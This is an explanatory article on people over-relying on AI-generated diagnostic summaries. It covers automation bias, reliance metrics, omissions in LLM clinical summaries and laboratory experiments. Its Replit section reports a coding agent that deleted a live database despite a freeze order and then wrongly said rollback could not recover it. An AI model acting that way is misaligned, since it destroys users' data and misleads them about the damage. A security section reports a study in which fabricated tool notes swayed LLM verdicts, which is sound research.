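# Over-reliance on AI-generated diagnostic summaries by human decision-makers

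## Diagnoses received second-hand from machines

An AI-generated diagnostic summary is a short statement, produced by a computer system, of what is wrong with a patient, an engine or a piece of software. A doctor may act on a scan report, an engineer on a fault message from a turbine, or a programmer on an account of why a server crashed. Each of them has a second-hand diagnosis, meaning one that came from another party instead of from the evidence itself. People relied on such diagnoses before computers existed, and surgeons have long operated on the basis of a radiologist's report. With AI, the diagnosis comes from a machine. The danger is over-reliance, which means accepting the machine's output when it is wrong.

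### From the scan to the treatment

In an invented case, a woman of 58 comes to an emergency department short of breath, nine days after a hip replacement. The staff take a CT scan of her chest and draw blood. The scan has several hundred images, and those of the lower right lung are blurred because she could not hold her breath. Her blood shows a raised D-dimer (a protein fragment whose level rises when the body breaks down a clot, and also after an operation) and a haemoglobin of 94 grams per litre, down from 118 three days earlier. Anyone working only from these files would not know that she is pale and has noticed that her stools are black.

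An AI system uses a patient's images and blood results to compute a probability of 0.71 that a clot is blocking an artery in her lower right lung, a condition called pulmonary embolism. Most of the remaining 0.29 is the chance that her breathing caused the dark patch on the images. The recipient sees only the probability and the location. The output omits the blur that lowered the probability and the patient's falling haemoglobin, because the designers built the system to find clots.

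A large language model (LLM), the type of text-generating AI system behind chatbots, then turns the output into two lines: "Acute pulmonary embolism, right lower lobe. Raised D-dimer supports the diagnosis." These lines also leave out the 0.71, so a reader cannot tell them from the ones the model would have produced at 0.99.

Suppose a doctor, between two other patients, reads an AI-generated summary of a scan with the diagnosis "pulmonary embolism". The diagnosis fits the patient, a breathless woman nine days out of surgery, so he orders an anticoagulant, a drug that keeps blood from clotting, without opening the scan. The order reaches the ward with his name and the diagnosis on it, but nothing to show that a machine made the diagnosis or that nobody looked at the images. The nurse who gives the drug sees that it is the usual treatment for the diagnosis.

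The dark patch was blur. The woman has a bleeding stomach ulcer, which explains her breathlessness, black stools and haemoglobin level. The anticoagulant makes the ulcer bleed faster.

The raw evidence, meaning the images and the blood results, stayed in the hospital's files the whole time. A few minutes with either would have raised a doubt, though a doctor may not have time to do this for every patient. Looking at them would have been independent verification, which means checking a diagnosis against the raw evidence or against a source whose errors do not depend on the machine's. Asking the same LLM for a second summary of the same output would not have been an independent check, because both summaries would have relied on the same diagnosis.

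### Detection, diagnosis, recommendation, action

Human-factors research, the study of how people work with technical systems, has a standard model that divides a chain like this one into four successive stages. The model comes from *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), which was written to give designers an objective basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far. The first stage, information acquisition, is gathering readings, here the scan and the blood tests. Information analysis is working out what they mean. Decision making and response selection is choosing what to do, and action execution is doing it.

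The everyday words detection, diagnosis, recommendation and action almost match these stages, except that detection and diagnosis both belong to information analysis. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, illustrate this with two alarms. A master alarm signals only that something is wrong, while a more specific alarm identifies the critical situation. Both support information analysis, but the specific alarm does so at a higher level. A recommendation belongs to the decision-making stage, and a response carried out by the system belongs to the last stage.

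A machine's degree of automation is how much of the whole chain it does. The degree rises when the machine does more within a stage or takes on a later one. The two lines about the woman's lung are information analysis. A third line, "Start anticoagulation", would extend the summary into decision making. If the software also placed the order and the pump started by itself, the doctor would have very little left to do.

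Manzey and colleagues built these steps into an experiment. They had 56 engineering students supervise a simulated life-support system for a space capsule, where any of nine faults could affect the oxygen or nitrogen supply. One version of the automated aid gave only a diagnosis and left the student to plan and carry out the response. Another added a list of actions. The most automated version carried out the repair itself once the student had confirmed the diagnosis and the plan. A control group worked without any aid. Everyone could check the raw data, but they had to click on a tank, flow meter or history graph, which then stayed visible for ten seconds. Two to four such readings were enough to verify most diagnoses. A doctor reading a summary with the scan one click away is in a similar position.

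An aid that only gives a diagnosis leaves the decision to the human, but the evidence is mixed on whether this makes it safer than an aid that also gives advice. Manzey and colleagues describe an earlier study by Sarter and Schroeder of pilots who met ice in flight. One aid told the pilots whether the ice was on the wing or the tailplane, and another also recommended a response. When the information was wrong, pilots did worse with either aid than with none, and worst with the aid that recommended a response. In the life-support experiment, however, Manzey and colleagues found over-trusting behaviour at every degree of automation, including when the aid only gave a diagnosis. This makes some sense for medicine too, because the name of a condition often all but settles the treatment, as it did for the doctor in the example, who received no recommendation.

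### Names for the errors

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's advice instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. Manzey and colleagues credit the idea to Mosier and Skitka, who described it in 1996. One consequence is the commission error, in which a person follows a machine's wrong advice, as happened with the order for the anticoagulant.

The doctor also made an omission error, which means he missed a problem because the machine did not flag it. The summary did not mention the haemoglobin, and he did not look for it. Avoiding the commission error required him to doubt a statement in the summary, but he would have found the bleeding ulcer only by looking for something the summary left out.

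Complacency means checking a machine less often than its reliability and the stakes warrant, so accepting a diagnosis unchecked is not always complacent. A mechanic can sensibly let a nearly faultless sensor decide when to replace a cabin air filter. A doctor would be complacent to accept a machine's reading of a blurred scan without checking it before prescribing a drug that can cause fatal bleeding.

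Researchers do not distinguish automation bias from complacency consistently. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, by Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, links automation bias to incorrect advice and complacency to missing advice, which is nearly the same as the distinction between commission and omission errors. Manzey and colleagues distinguish them differently. They say a person may make a commission error after seeing the contradictory evidence and discounting it, or without having looked at it, and they equate not looking with complacency in someone who monitors a machine. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) reviewed research on both phenomena, noted that investigators had typically considered them separately, and tried to explain them together. Explaining why people fail to look requires studying attention and workload, but naming the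 errors only requires recognizing that the same wrong order can follow a faulty check or no check at all.

Over-reliance and under-reliance describe results, regardless of the person's reasoning. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a doctor who over-relies on AI by wrongly accepting its diagnosis without asking whether it matches the patient's symptoms. Under-reliance means rejecting a machine's output when it is right. If the woman's clot had been real and the doctor had dismissed the summary, he would have under-relied on it, and she might have died of that error instead. A remedy for over-reliance that simply makes people distrust machines will therefore cause other harm.

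Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, so a person can rely on advice without trusting its source. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, give the example of a bank customer who does not trust the adviser but concludes that following the advice is still the best option. A busy doctor may do the same with an AI-generated diagnostic summary. Asking users how much they trust a system therefore does not measure whether they follow it, or whether they should. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* and also concluded that high trust can accompany inappropriate reliance.

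### Why agreement does not show reliance

Counting how often people's final answers match the machine's is a flawed way to measure reliance, because people also match a machine when they would have given the same answer without it. If a doctor and an AI system both find a fracture, the doctor may have deferred to the system or found the fracture independently. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) makes this criticism of agreement-based measures of reliance on LLMs.

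Schemmer and colleagues get around it by making the person judge first. The participant studies the case alone and commits to an answer, then sees the machine's answer, then gives a final one. Each of the three answers can be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. Schemmer and colleagues discard the four in which the person's first answer and the machine's are the same, since nobody can tell there who relied on whom. The other four are the reliance outcomes:

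- Correct self-reliance (CSR): the person was right, the machine is wrong, and the person stays put.
- Over-reliance (OR): the person was right, the machine is wrong, and the person switches.
- Correct AI reliance (CAIR): the person was wrong, the machine is right, and the person switches.
- Incorrect self-reliance (ISR): the person was wrong, the machine is right, and the person stays put. This is under-reliance.

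Two ratios summarise them. Relative AI reliance is the share of rescues the person accepted, out of all the cases in which the machine could have corrected a mistake:

Relative AI reliance = CAIR / (CAIR + ISR)

Relative self-reliance is the share of correct first answers that survived wrong advice:

Relative self-reliance = CSR / (CSR + OR)

Both measures run from 0 to 1, where 1 is best. Schemmer and colleagues do not expect anyone to reach 1 on both, partly because some machine errors are random and have no pattern a person could recognise.

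The hypothetical counts below illustrate the ratios. Two doctors each judge whether the same 200 scans show a clot, see the AI system's answer, and then make a final decision.

| First answer | Machine's answer | Final answer | Outcome | Doctor A | Doctor B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Right | CSR | 12 | 18 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | OR | 18 | 12 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | CAIR | 30 | 36 |
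| Wrong | Right | Wrong | ISR | 10 | 4 |
| Right | Right | Right | Not counted | 120 | 120 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Not counted | 10 | 10 |

For Doctor A, relative AI reliance is 30 / (30 + 10) = 0.75 and relative self-reliance is 12 / (12 + 18) = 0.40. For Doctor B the figures are 36 / (36 + 4) = 0.90 and 18 / (18 + 12) = 0.60.

Doctor B is better at telling good advice from bad, but both doctors end up agreeing with the machine on 178 of the 200 scans (89%), and both change their minds 48 times. A hospital that recorded only agreement or changes of mind would conclude that the two doctors use the system identically. Raees and Papangelis found that eight of their 22 studies reported the rate of agreement and eight reported the rate of changes of mind. They note that neither rate shows whether the reliance was appropriate.

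Final accuracy is more informative, but it can make a doctor's reliance on the machine look better than it is. Each doctor alone is right on 150 scans (75%) and the machine on 160 (80%). With the machine's help, Doctor A reaches 162 (81%) and Doctor B 174 (87%). Schemmer and colleagues propose calling reliance appropriate when the person and the machine together outperform either one alone, and Doctor A meets that standard by one percentage point. Yet Doctor A gave up a correct diagnosis in 18 of the 30 cases where the machine wrongly contradicted it. For anyone worried about wrong diagnoses, the share of correct diagnoses Doctor A kept in those cases (0.40) matters more than the 81% final accuracy.

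The two ratios can also move in opposite directions, which is why both are reported. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compared different ways of explaining an AI system's advice. Explanations that included examples made people easier to correct than explanations that only pointed to features of the case (higher relative AI reliance), but easier to mislead than no explanation at all (lower relative self-reliance). The ranges of uncertainty were wide (the drop in self-reliance could be anything from 1.0% to 24.6%), so the results are more informative about the direction of the effects than their size.

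OR in this scheme is narrower than over-reliance in the ordinary sense, because it counts only cases in which the person was right at first. An older convention, which Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, also counts cases in which the person and the machine were both wrong and the person kept the shared answer. By that convention, Doctor A over-relied in 28 of the machine's 40 errors (70%), rather than 18 of 30 (60%). Two studies can therefore report different rates of over-reliance for the same behaviour. The scheme also fits yes-or-no questions best. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) applied it to 46 people who had to decide whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. With three possible diseases, a person and a machine can both be wrong and still disagree, and none of the four outcomes covers that case.

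Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices, mostly lay people or paid online workers. Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 online participants to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Their model was 86% accurate, but they chose the 16 reviews so that half of its advice would be wrong, a far higher error rate than most people would accept at work. Researchers can use such experiments to show that a measure works, but not to estimate how often doctors follow wrong diagnoses.

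The judge-first design also differs from the situation in which second-hand diagnoses usually do harm. The doctor in the emergency department read the summary before he had formed a view of the scan, so he had no first answer, and his mistake would not appear in either ratio. An observer could record only that the machine was wrong and that he accepted its diagnosis.

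## What AI-generated diagnostic summaries leave out and get wrong

Every summary leaves something out because it is meant for doctors who don't have time to read the whole record. A summary is misleading when a reader who trusts it comes to believe something false about the patient. It may contain invented content, omit a finding, leave out the uncertainty about a diagnosis and any alternative diagnoses, or present an inference as an observation. Most of these errors are hard to notice without checking the record.

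### What a reader can notice

Invented content, usually called hallucination, is the best known of these errors. Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, collected comments from ten physicians who tried an LLM tool inside their hospital's record system. One summary gave the wrong severity for a patient's aortic stenosis, a narrowing of a heart valve. "Moderate" and "severe" both read naturally there, so a reader would have to check the cardiologist's note to confirm the severity. Readers who see just the summary will catch an invention only if it is absurd, contradicts another line or conflicts with what they already know about the patient.

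A summary can be wrong even when all the data in it are real. Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues (2026) found in *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments* that their LLM sometimes attributed old test results to the current visit, which could falsely reassure a doctor. Adding example summaries to the LLM's instructions made this error less common but did not eliminate it.

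Omissions are more common than inventions. Kahl and colleagues analysed comments on 147 summaries and counted 46 remarks about missing information and five about hallucinated or erroneous information. One summary left out that the patient was having tests for a kidney transplant, although this was in one of the notes the tool had summarised. The tool used an early version of GPT-4 that could take in only a few notes at a time, and 27 remarks concerned that limit, so newer systems may omit less.

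Kahl and colleagues also point out that missing information is harder to detect than a hallucination. Readers can question an invented statement because it is on the page, but they notice a gap only where they expect an entry. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, a study at a Dutch hospital, 20 of 292 AI-generated summaries scored very low for completeness, and five of those lacked a diagnosis or working diagnosis. Any doctor would notice a missing diagnosis, but few would notice a missing haemoglobin value in a summary about a clot in the lung.

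Summaries can leave out doctors' uncertainty without readers noticing. If the word "suspected" is missing, a diagnosis reads the same whether doctors confirmed it or abandoned it. A reviewer in the study by Golchini and colleagues complained that two summaries of one patient both recorded a clot in a vein that drains the brain. Doctors had suspected the clot at first, but the final MRI scan did not appear to show it. A physician had written one of the two summaries, so this error is not unique to AI.

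When an AI-generated summary presents an inference as an observation, the wording sometimes contains a small clue. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries of simulated primary care* describes an AI-generated summary that recorded a decision to increase a patient's diabetes medication "due to worsening control". In the record, the dose was increased because the patient had tolerated the lower one, and nobody had yet repeated the blood test that measures control. The increase was real, but the LLM had supplied a plausible reason for it. Words such as "due to" can alert a reader to an inference, but they don't show whether the doctor or the LLM made it. The physician who spotted this error classed it as a hallucination, but another might have called it an inaccuracy, so the rates of each error type in such studies depend partly on who classifies the errors.

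### Stanford's pilot of hospital-course summaries

The hospital course is the part of a discharge summary that tells a patient's next doctors what happened during the stay. François Grolleau and colleagues at Stanford tested AI-generated versions in everyday use and published the results as *Physician-Reported Safety Outcomes* in JAMA Network Open in May 2026. From August to October 2025, an LLM system called MedAgentBrief used doctors' notes to draft a hospital course every night for the patients on one medical unit. It checked each draft for hallucinations and linked every statement to its source note. The unit's 11 physicians received the drafts by email and could use, edit or ignore them.

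The physicians used AI text in 219 of 384 discharges (57%). They gave detailed feedback on 100 summaries, reporting omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and hallucinations in two. They rated 88 of the 100 unedited summaries as having no potential for harm. *MedAgentBrief*, the team's conference abstract, reports that physicians thought 11 of the other 12 might cause mild harm, though they considered this unlikely for nine. They rated the twelfth as likely to cause moderate harm and none as likely to cause severe harm.

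In the moderate case, described in Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries*, the summary recorded that a patient had moved from intravenous to oral antibiotics. It left out that the patient had already finished a nine-day course and was taking the oral drug to prevent infection because of an unrelated condition. A reader would naturally conclude that the original infection still needed treatment. Independent reviewers later decided that the summary posed no risk, so doctors who knew the facts disagreed about whether the omission mattered.

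TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* reports, quoting the paper, that some summaries also lacked plans for stable chronic conditions and some gave too little emphasis to details they mentioned. Others showed "incomplete conveyance of diagnostic uncertainty or competing diagnoses". Grolleau and colleagues argue that physicians could spot the omissions on review, and that none changed an immediate treatment decision.

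This is a reasonable defence for the physicians in the pilot, who were treating the patients and could remember which diagnoses they had considered. It is weaker for whoever reads the summary next. Suppose a hospital treats a man for pneumonia without ruling out heart failure, and the summary lists only "pneumonia". Three weeks later he is breathless again, and his family doctor, seeing only that diagnosis, may well prescribe more antibiotics. A mention of possible heart failure would have given her a reason to examine his heart.

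According to epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026), many of the missing items were events that happened after the overnight draft, or laboratory and pathology results stored outside the notes. Better wording would not have prevented these omissions, because the LLM never received the information. In other cases it had the details but did not identify them as important.

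The 88% figure may also include summaries with omissions that the raters missed, because the people using the tool rated the summaries themselves and could report only the errors they noticed. The feedback covered 40% of the summaries that physicians used but only 7% of those they did not use (12 of 165). If physicians rejected some drafts because of errors, the sample makes the tool look safer than it was. Even in a random sample, finding no severe case among 100 summaries would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

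Nearly a third of the physicians estimated that the tool saved them more than 15 minutes per summary. But the record system's logs, available for seven physicians, showed that median writing time fell by at most 2.9 minutes and rose for two of them. Potential harm to a patient is surely harder to judge than writing time, which is another reason for caution about the physicians' judgments of harm.

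The pilot had no comparison group, so it does not show whether physicians writing unaided would have omitted less. A summary can also include something its reader would have missed. April Liang, a Stanford physician who co-wrote the paper, recalled an AI-generated summary that highlighted a patient's anaemia. The anaemia was not central to the hospital stay, but the patient's regular doctors needed to know about it.

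### Blinded comparisons with doctors' own summaries

Williams and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) did make the comparison with doctors, in *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025). They took 100 hospital stays of three to six days and had 22 physicians review two accounts of each, one by a physician and one by an LLM, without knowing which was which. Two reviewers assessed each account. The mean results were:

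| Measure | LLM | Physician |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality (1 to 5) | 3.67 | 3.77 |
| Concision (1 to 5) | 4.01 | 3.70 |
| Coherence (1 to 5) | 4.16 | 4.01 |
| Comprehensiveness (1 to 5) | 3.72 | 4.13 |
| Errors per summary | 2.91 | 1.82 |
| Potential harm of each error (0 to 7) | 1.35 | 1.34 |
| Potential harm of the whole summary (0 to 7) | 0.84 | 0.36 |

*Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, another UCSF study, gives an adapted harm scale of this kind, on which 0 means no potential for harm, 1 means distress or inconvenience, 4 means permanent harm and 7 means death. Both averages for whole summaries are therefore low. But an average below 1 describes the typical summary, and patients are more likely to be harmed by an exceptional one. One LLM summary scored 4 or more as a whole, and no physician's summary did.

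Each LLM error was about as dangerous as a physician error, so the LLM's summaries probably scored worse for harm because they contained more errors. The reviewers still showed no significant preference between the LLM's summaries and the physicians'. They found the LLM's summaries shorter and more coherent, but neither quality helps a reader notice what is missing. Williams and colleagues did this analysis in July 2024, so the error rates may not hold for current models.

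The amount of editing a summary needs is also an unreliable guide to its accuracy. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (2025), physicians revised hospital course summaries from 100 admissions to meet a quality standard. On average, they changed 31.5% of the LLM-written text and 44.8% of the physician-written text, yet the LLM's summaries contained more confabulations (invented content).

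Another study at UCSF, by Golchini and colleagues, was more favourable to the LLM. It examined the one-sentence summary that opens an emergency physician's notes on a patient. For 99 visits, 21 emergency physicians compared the original sentence with one by GPT-4o, again without knowing who had written which. They preferred the LLM's sentence in 50 cases and the physician's in 38, and rated the two equally in 11. The LLM's sentences scored 4.18 out of 5 for accuracy, against 3.40 for the physicians', and also scored higher for completeness and clinical usefulness.

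Those accuracy scores measure how well each sentence agreed with the notes available to the LLM, not whether it was true of the patient. The original physician had also seen and questioned the patient, and anything learned that way could look unsupported. One reviewer preferred the LLM's sentence because it did not have "invented" medical history, but the other physician may have heard that history at the bedside. A doctor who wrote that the woman with the bleeding ulcer was pale and had black stools could have lost marks for accuracy. Golchini and colleagues acknowledge this bias and say the LLM's true advantage is probably smaller than their figures suggest. Only one physician reviewed each case, so they could not measure agreement between reviewers.

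The study also shows that omissions can happen before the LLM starts writing. The LLM first chose which notes to use, based on their titles and the patient's main complaint, and it used 53% of the available notes. Its choices were often sensible. For example, it requested heart tracings for every patient with shortness of breath and for none with back pain. But a finding in an unselected note could not reach the summary unless another note repeated it.

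A larger trial, NCT07438743, should show how such tools affect doctors' work. The University of California, Los Angeles planned to randomise 284 outpatient clinicians to use an AI chart summariser or to work as usual. The registry entry, reproduced in Syfrah (2026), dates from March 2026, before the trial's planned end on 1 May, and contains no results. The main outcome is how demanding clinicians find preparing for a visit, so a good result would not establish that the summaries were accurate. According to the entry, the system does not store its summaries in the patient's chart, so if one misled a doctor, an investigator might have no copy of what the doctor had read.

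### When a summary rests on another machine's verdict

In the emergency-department example, the LLM took its diagnosis from an imaging system and never saw the scan. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) studied how LLMs used in computer security treat another program's findings when the LLMs do have the evidence. Programmers use static-analysis tools to check code for flaws without running it, and some now pass the results to an LLM for a final judgement.

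Liu and Gao gave LLMs pairs of short C or C++ programs, one version with a known security flaw and one with the flaw repaired, and asked them to decide whether each version was vulnerable or safe. The code came with notes written in the style of a static-analysis tool, some true and some fabricated. A fabricated note was either a false assurance that a flawed version contained the safety check it lacked, or a false alarm that a repaired version lacked the check it contained. One false assurance cited line 12 as the place where the program made sure a number was not negative, but the LLM could have seen from the code that line 12 only returned an error code.

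The model deepseek-chat caught 75% of the flawed versions when given true notes, but 64% when given false assurances about the same operations. Of the seven models that Liu and Gao tested later, four lost between 13 and 19 percentage points. False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy for any model. They helped deepseek-chat, which correctly cleared 79% of the repaired versions after a false alarm and 67% after true notes. The model seems to have looked in the right place in the code because of the alarm, and found the check there.

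Accuracy alone can hide this kind of deference. A model that calls almost everything vulnerable will catch most flaws whatever the notes contain. Liu and Gao therefore measured how far false notes moved a model's verdicts towards the notes' own claim, compared with true notes:

Assurance shift = P(safe | false assurance) − P(safe | true notes), for flawed versions

Alarm shift = P(vulnerable | false alarm) − P(vulnerable | true notes), for repaired versions

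Asymmetry = assurance shift − alarm shift

An asymmetry of zero would mean that a model followed both kinds of false note equally. Across the seven later models, the average asymmetry was +0.16 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.24), and it was positive for six of the seven. The average assurance shift was +0.11 and the average alarm shift was −0.06, so false alarms pushed verdicts slightly away from their claim.

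The models could often refute the false assurances but did not try. In its ordinary audits, deepseek-chat disputed 80% of false alarms but only 28% of false assurances. When Liu and Gao asked it in a separate request to check each claim against the code, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances. Some of the gap in the ordinary audits may exist because refuting an assurance is harder, since it requires establishing that a check is absent, while refuting an alarm only requires finding one. Liu and Gao think the models search the code when told that something is missing, but stop looking when told that it is present.

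Telling the LLM to be careful did not reliably help. Presenting the assurances as claims to verify raised deepseek-chat's accuracy on flawed versions from 64% to 82%, but on a fresh set of programs accuracy rose only from 38% to 45%, which could be chance. Checking each claim separately, then showing the model which ones the code contradicted, worked better, raising accuracy under false assurances from 54% to 66% in a test on 300 new pairs. A second model gained half as much, which could also be chance.

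The researchers wrote the false notes themselves, so the experiment does not measure how often real tools give false assurances. But it shows that an LLM's agreement with a scanner may not be independent verification, even when the LLM can see the code.

### The Replit database

A coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software by itself, can report on damage it has caused. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit's coding agent when it deleted the app's live database, despite his order to freeze changes. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) reported the case and quoted Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, who confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable.

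Lemkin then had to find out whether the data could be recovered. Replit has a rollback function that returns a project to an earlier state, but the agent told him that rollback could not work here because it had destroyed every version of the database. He tried it anyway, according to Futurism's *Oops, AI Did It Again*. LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* reproduces his 18 July post, which describes the agent's answer and says that the rollback worked.

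The agent presented an inference as an observation. SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*, an account by Lemkin's company, explains that the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups and rollback. It also accuses the agent of deception, but the missing documentation alone could explain the false answer. The evidence for what the agent told Lemkin comes from him and his company. Masad's statements in Fortune confirm the deletion but do not address the answer about rollback.

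SaaStr writes that the false answer nearly prevented the recovery. Lemkin told Fortune that, in hindsight, he would have challenged the agent's account of the damage. He could have checked it without technical investigation. The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* found that Replit's quick-start guide already described the rollback function and specified that it covered database changes.

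## How people come to accept a wrong machine diagnosis

Lemkin recovered his database because he tested the agent's answer instead of accepting it. Incidents like his seldom show why some people test a machine's diagnosis and others don't, because nobody records what they looked at first. Researchers can record this in laboratory experiments, the most direct of which use AutoCAMS, the simulated life-support system in which Manzey and colleagues compared three versions of an automated aid.

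### The task and the measure of checking

AutoCAMS automatically keeps the air in the capsule within safe limits until a part such as a valve or sensor fails. A red alarm then comes on and a clock starts counting the seconds. The participant has to work out which part has failed and pick the matching repair from a menu. The repair takes 60 seconds, and in the basic version of the task the participant controls the affected gas by hand during that time. If the repair was wrong, the alarm stays red and the participant has to search again.

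Participants first learn to work without the aid, which displays its diagnosis along with the alarm. *Misuse of automation*, by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, describes how students practised for about four hours one day and had to pass a test the next before they used the aid. The experimenters told them that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and warned them to check every diagnosis before confirming it. The aid then gave a series of correct diagnoses, followed by a false one.

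At the same time, the students had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click an icon as fast as possible whenever it appeared, about twice a minute. Operators in real control rooms and doctors on wards have similar distractions.

Because students had to click to see a reading, the computer's log shows which ones each student opened before ordering a repair. The researchers had worked out in advance which readings settle each diagnosis. For the hardest faults, students also had to intervene in the system twice, because the readings alone could not tell one possible fault from another. The main measure of checking was a proportion:

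Checking score = necessary steps taken before the repair order / steps necessary to verify the diagnosis

A student who opened three of the four necessary readings scored 0.75. Any score below 1 counts as a shortfall, but whether skipping a check is irrational depends on how much time and effort the check takes.

### How many people followed the wrong diagnosis

In the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, 42 of the 56 students had a diagnostic aid. It diagnosed 18 faults correctly over two hours and then got one wrong. Of the students with the aid, 18 (43%) ordered the repair that matched the false diagnosis. Of the 14 students who worked without an aid, 13 identified the same fault correctly, so it was not a hard one.

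The aid still made the students more accurate overall. When its diagnosis was correct, nearly all their first repair orders were correct too, while the students without an aid were right about 91% of the time. Even including the false diagnosis, the aided students were right on roughly 98% of the 19 faults. But the aid's one false diagnosis led nearly half of them to misdiagnose a fault that was otherwise easy to identify.

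Other AutoCAMS experiments produced very different error rates. Manzey and colleagues cite an earlier one, by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, in which 21% of participants followed a false diagnosis. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, reported 74%. In a second experiment, Manzey and colleagues tested 88 students, half of whom had already seen the aid make a mistake, and 12.5% followed the false diagnosis. The log also shows how many of these people had opened everything they needed to catch the error:

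| Experiment | People with an aid | Followed the false diagnosis | Of these, had made a full check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bahner and colleagues | 23 | 17 (74%) | About 20% |
| Manzey and colleagues, first experiment | 42 | 18 (43%) | 11 (61%) |
| Manzey and colleagues, second experiment | 88 | 11 (12.5%) | 5 (45%) |

Among the 44 students in the second experiment who had not seen the aid fail, the rate was 20%, close to the 21% in the earlier study. The gap between 20% and 74% is too wide to be chance alone, even with groups this small, yet the studies used nearly the same simulation and all the participants were engineering students given the same kind of warning. One visible difference is that the students in the 74% study checked less. They opened an average of 60% of the relevant readings, compared with more than 90% of the necessary ones in the experiments by Manzey and colleagues, though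 the two lists of readings may not have matched exactly. Nobody has explained why they checked less. A single percentage for "automation bias" therefore means little without the conditions of the experiment that produced it.

### Three routes to the same error

People most often followed a false diagnosis because they had not looked at the evidence, as with the emergency doctor who did not open the scan. This accounted for roughly 27 of the 46 errors in the three experiments. More surprisingly, the last column of the table shows that the other 19 people had opened every reading they needed and still followed the false diagnosis.

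People who accepted the wrong diagnosis may have noticed that the readings contradicted it but trusted the aid instead, which is called discounting. Or they may have looked at the readings without taking them in. This resembles inattentional blindness, in which people fail to see something they are looking straight at because their attention is elsewhere.

The timing data from the first experiment suggest that students who followed the false diagnosis looked at the readings without taking them in. These students spent no longer on each reading than usual. Students who caught the false diagnosis spent noticeably longer than they had when the aid was right, presumably because something did not fit and they stopped to work it out. A student who noticed the conflict and weighed it before accepting the diagnosis would probably have slowed down too.

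Manzey and colleagues designed the second experiment to find out how students came to accept a false diagnosis. The simulation stopped as soon as a student had accepted or rejected it, and the student then had to report what the aid had diagnosed, which readings they had opened and how those readings compared. Of the 11 students who had accepted the diagnosis, six had not fully checked it. Four had opened everything but could not correctly report what they had seen. Only one could describe the contradictory readings, and he gave no clear reason for accepting the diagnosis.

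Three of the four who could not report the readings correctly said that the nitrogen flow had been normal, although the meter they had opened showed that it was much too low. They would have seen a normal flow if the aid's diagnosis had been correct. Forgetfulness is not a good explanation, because only four of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis had trouble recalling what they had checked.

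A memory test cannot fully distinguish people who never took in a reading from people who took it in and then misremembered it to fit the diagnosis. The timing data make the first explanation more likely, but they come from a different group of students. Eleven people are also too few to say how common each route is in general.

The shares would probably differ in medicine as well. The AutoCAMS readings clearly contradicted the false diagnosis, and the students knew how to interpret them, so there was little room for honest doubt. A doctor who sees a dark patch on a blurred scan and is unsure what it is may reasonably think that a system trained on many thousands of scans is the better judge, so discounting could be much more common in medicine than one case in 11.

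The different ways people come to accept a wrong diagnosis matter because they leave different records and need different remedies. If the emergency doctor had opened the scan for a few seconds, expecting a clot, he might have thought he saw one. The hospital's records would have shown that he reviewed the images, and an investigator might have concluded that he had verified the diagnosis. Making evidence easier to open helps people who would otherwise not look, but not people who open it routinely without reading it.

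Earlier checking habits predicted some of the errors. In the experiment by Bahner and colleagues, the diagnostic aid was right about the first nine faults. During those faults, the students who later followed its false diagnosis opened 49% of the relevant readings, while those who later caught the error opened 89%. Incomplete checking did no harm as long as the aid was correct, so the first group had no reason to notice that they were checking too little.

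### What changed after the aid had failed once

Every participant had heard that the aid could be wrong. Manzey and colleagues used their second experiment to find out whether seeing it happen has more effect. For half of the 88 students, the first diagnosis of the session was false. The aid then gave either five or 20 correct diagnoses before the final false one. The numbers who followed that last diagnosis were:

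| | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Had not seen the aid fail | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| Had seen the aid fail once | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

One earlier machine failure cut the number of people who made the error from nine in 44 to two in 44. That difference of seven people is only just statistically significant. A long run of correct diagnoses did not make errors more likely overall. Manzey and colleagues had expected it to, on the theory that people check less and less as long as nothing goes wrong.

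Students in the longer session also rated their trust in the aid on a ten-point scale. Among those who saw the aid fail early, trust fell sharply, and they regained much of it after about 20 correct diagnoses. Their checking stayed high even as their trust returned, at 97.4% of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0% for students who had not seen a failure.

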